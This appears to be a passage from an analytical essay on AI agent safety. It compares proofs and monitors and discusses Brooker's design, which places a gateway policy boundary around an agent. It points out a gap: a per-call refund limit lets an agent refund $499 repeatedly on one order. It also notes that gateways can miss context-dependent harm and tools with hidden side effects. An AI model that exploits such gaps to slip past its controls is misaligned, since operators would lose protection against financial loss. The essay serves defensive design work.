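A proof is better when a half-finished task would do harm, as with a set of linked payments, and when the agent can write the program in the supported part of Python. A monitor is better when the next step depends on what the agent finds, or when the program is too complicated to analyse. Adam and colleagues suggest avoiding half-finished work under a monitor by grouping an agent's tool calls into transactions, so that either all the changes take effect or none do. This could work for files, because the system can hold back changes until the end. The system can't recall a sent email, so it would have to delay sending.

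### A boundary outside the agent

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker argues that the most important control is a strict boundary around the agent. People use agents because agents can work around unexpected obstacles on their own. Brooker thinks training and careful instructions make an agent more likely to succeed, but can't guarantee safety without removing the flexibility that makes the agent useful. The boundary limits what the agent can do without restricting how it reasons.

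In Brooker's design, the agent runs in an isolated environment and can send network traffic only to a gateway. The gateway determines which tools the agent can use and checks every call against a fixed policy. If that policy limits a refund to the original price and allows one refund per order, the business knows the most it can lose on any order, whatever instructions an attacker slips into the agent's input. Brooker works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services and describes its product, so he has an interest in the argument, but the argument doesn't depend on that product.

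Brooker's sample policy is weaker than the rule in his text. It allows a particular user to make refunds of less than $500, regardless of the original price or earlier refunds. Unless the refund tool has its own limits, an agent could refund $499 ten times for the same order. Enforcing a limit on a series of actions requires either a record of past actions, which FORGE keeps, or an analysis of the whole program, as in ClauZ3.

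Other researchers have raised points that count against Brooker's argument, though they don't address him directly. Palumbo and colleagues note that the same email can be safe or unsafe depending on what the agent read earlier, so a gateway that looks only at the current call can't always decide correctly. Meijer wants a verifier to check the whole plan before the first action, so that nothing has to be undone. Adam and colleagues show that a permitted tool may do more than its description states. Brooker concedes in a footnote that the tools must not have unexpected side effects, but argues that cloud services already expect malicious clients and restrict them. That is less reassuring for a small tool downloaded from a stranger.

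All of these replies still need a boundary. FORGE works only if every relevant action passes through the monitor. Moon and Varshney's proof works only if every effect passes through the framework, and ClauZ3's works only if the harness blocks every other way of acting.
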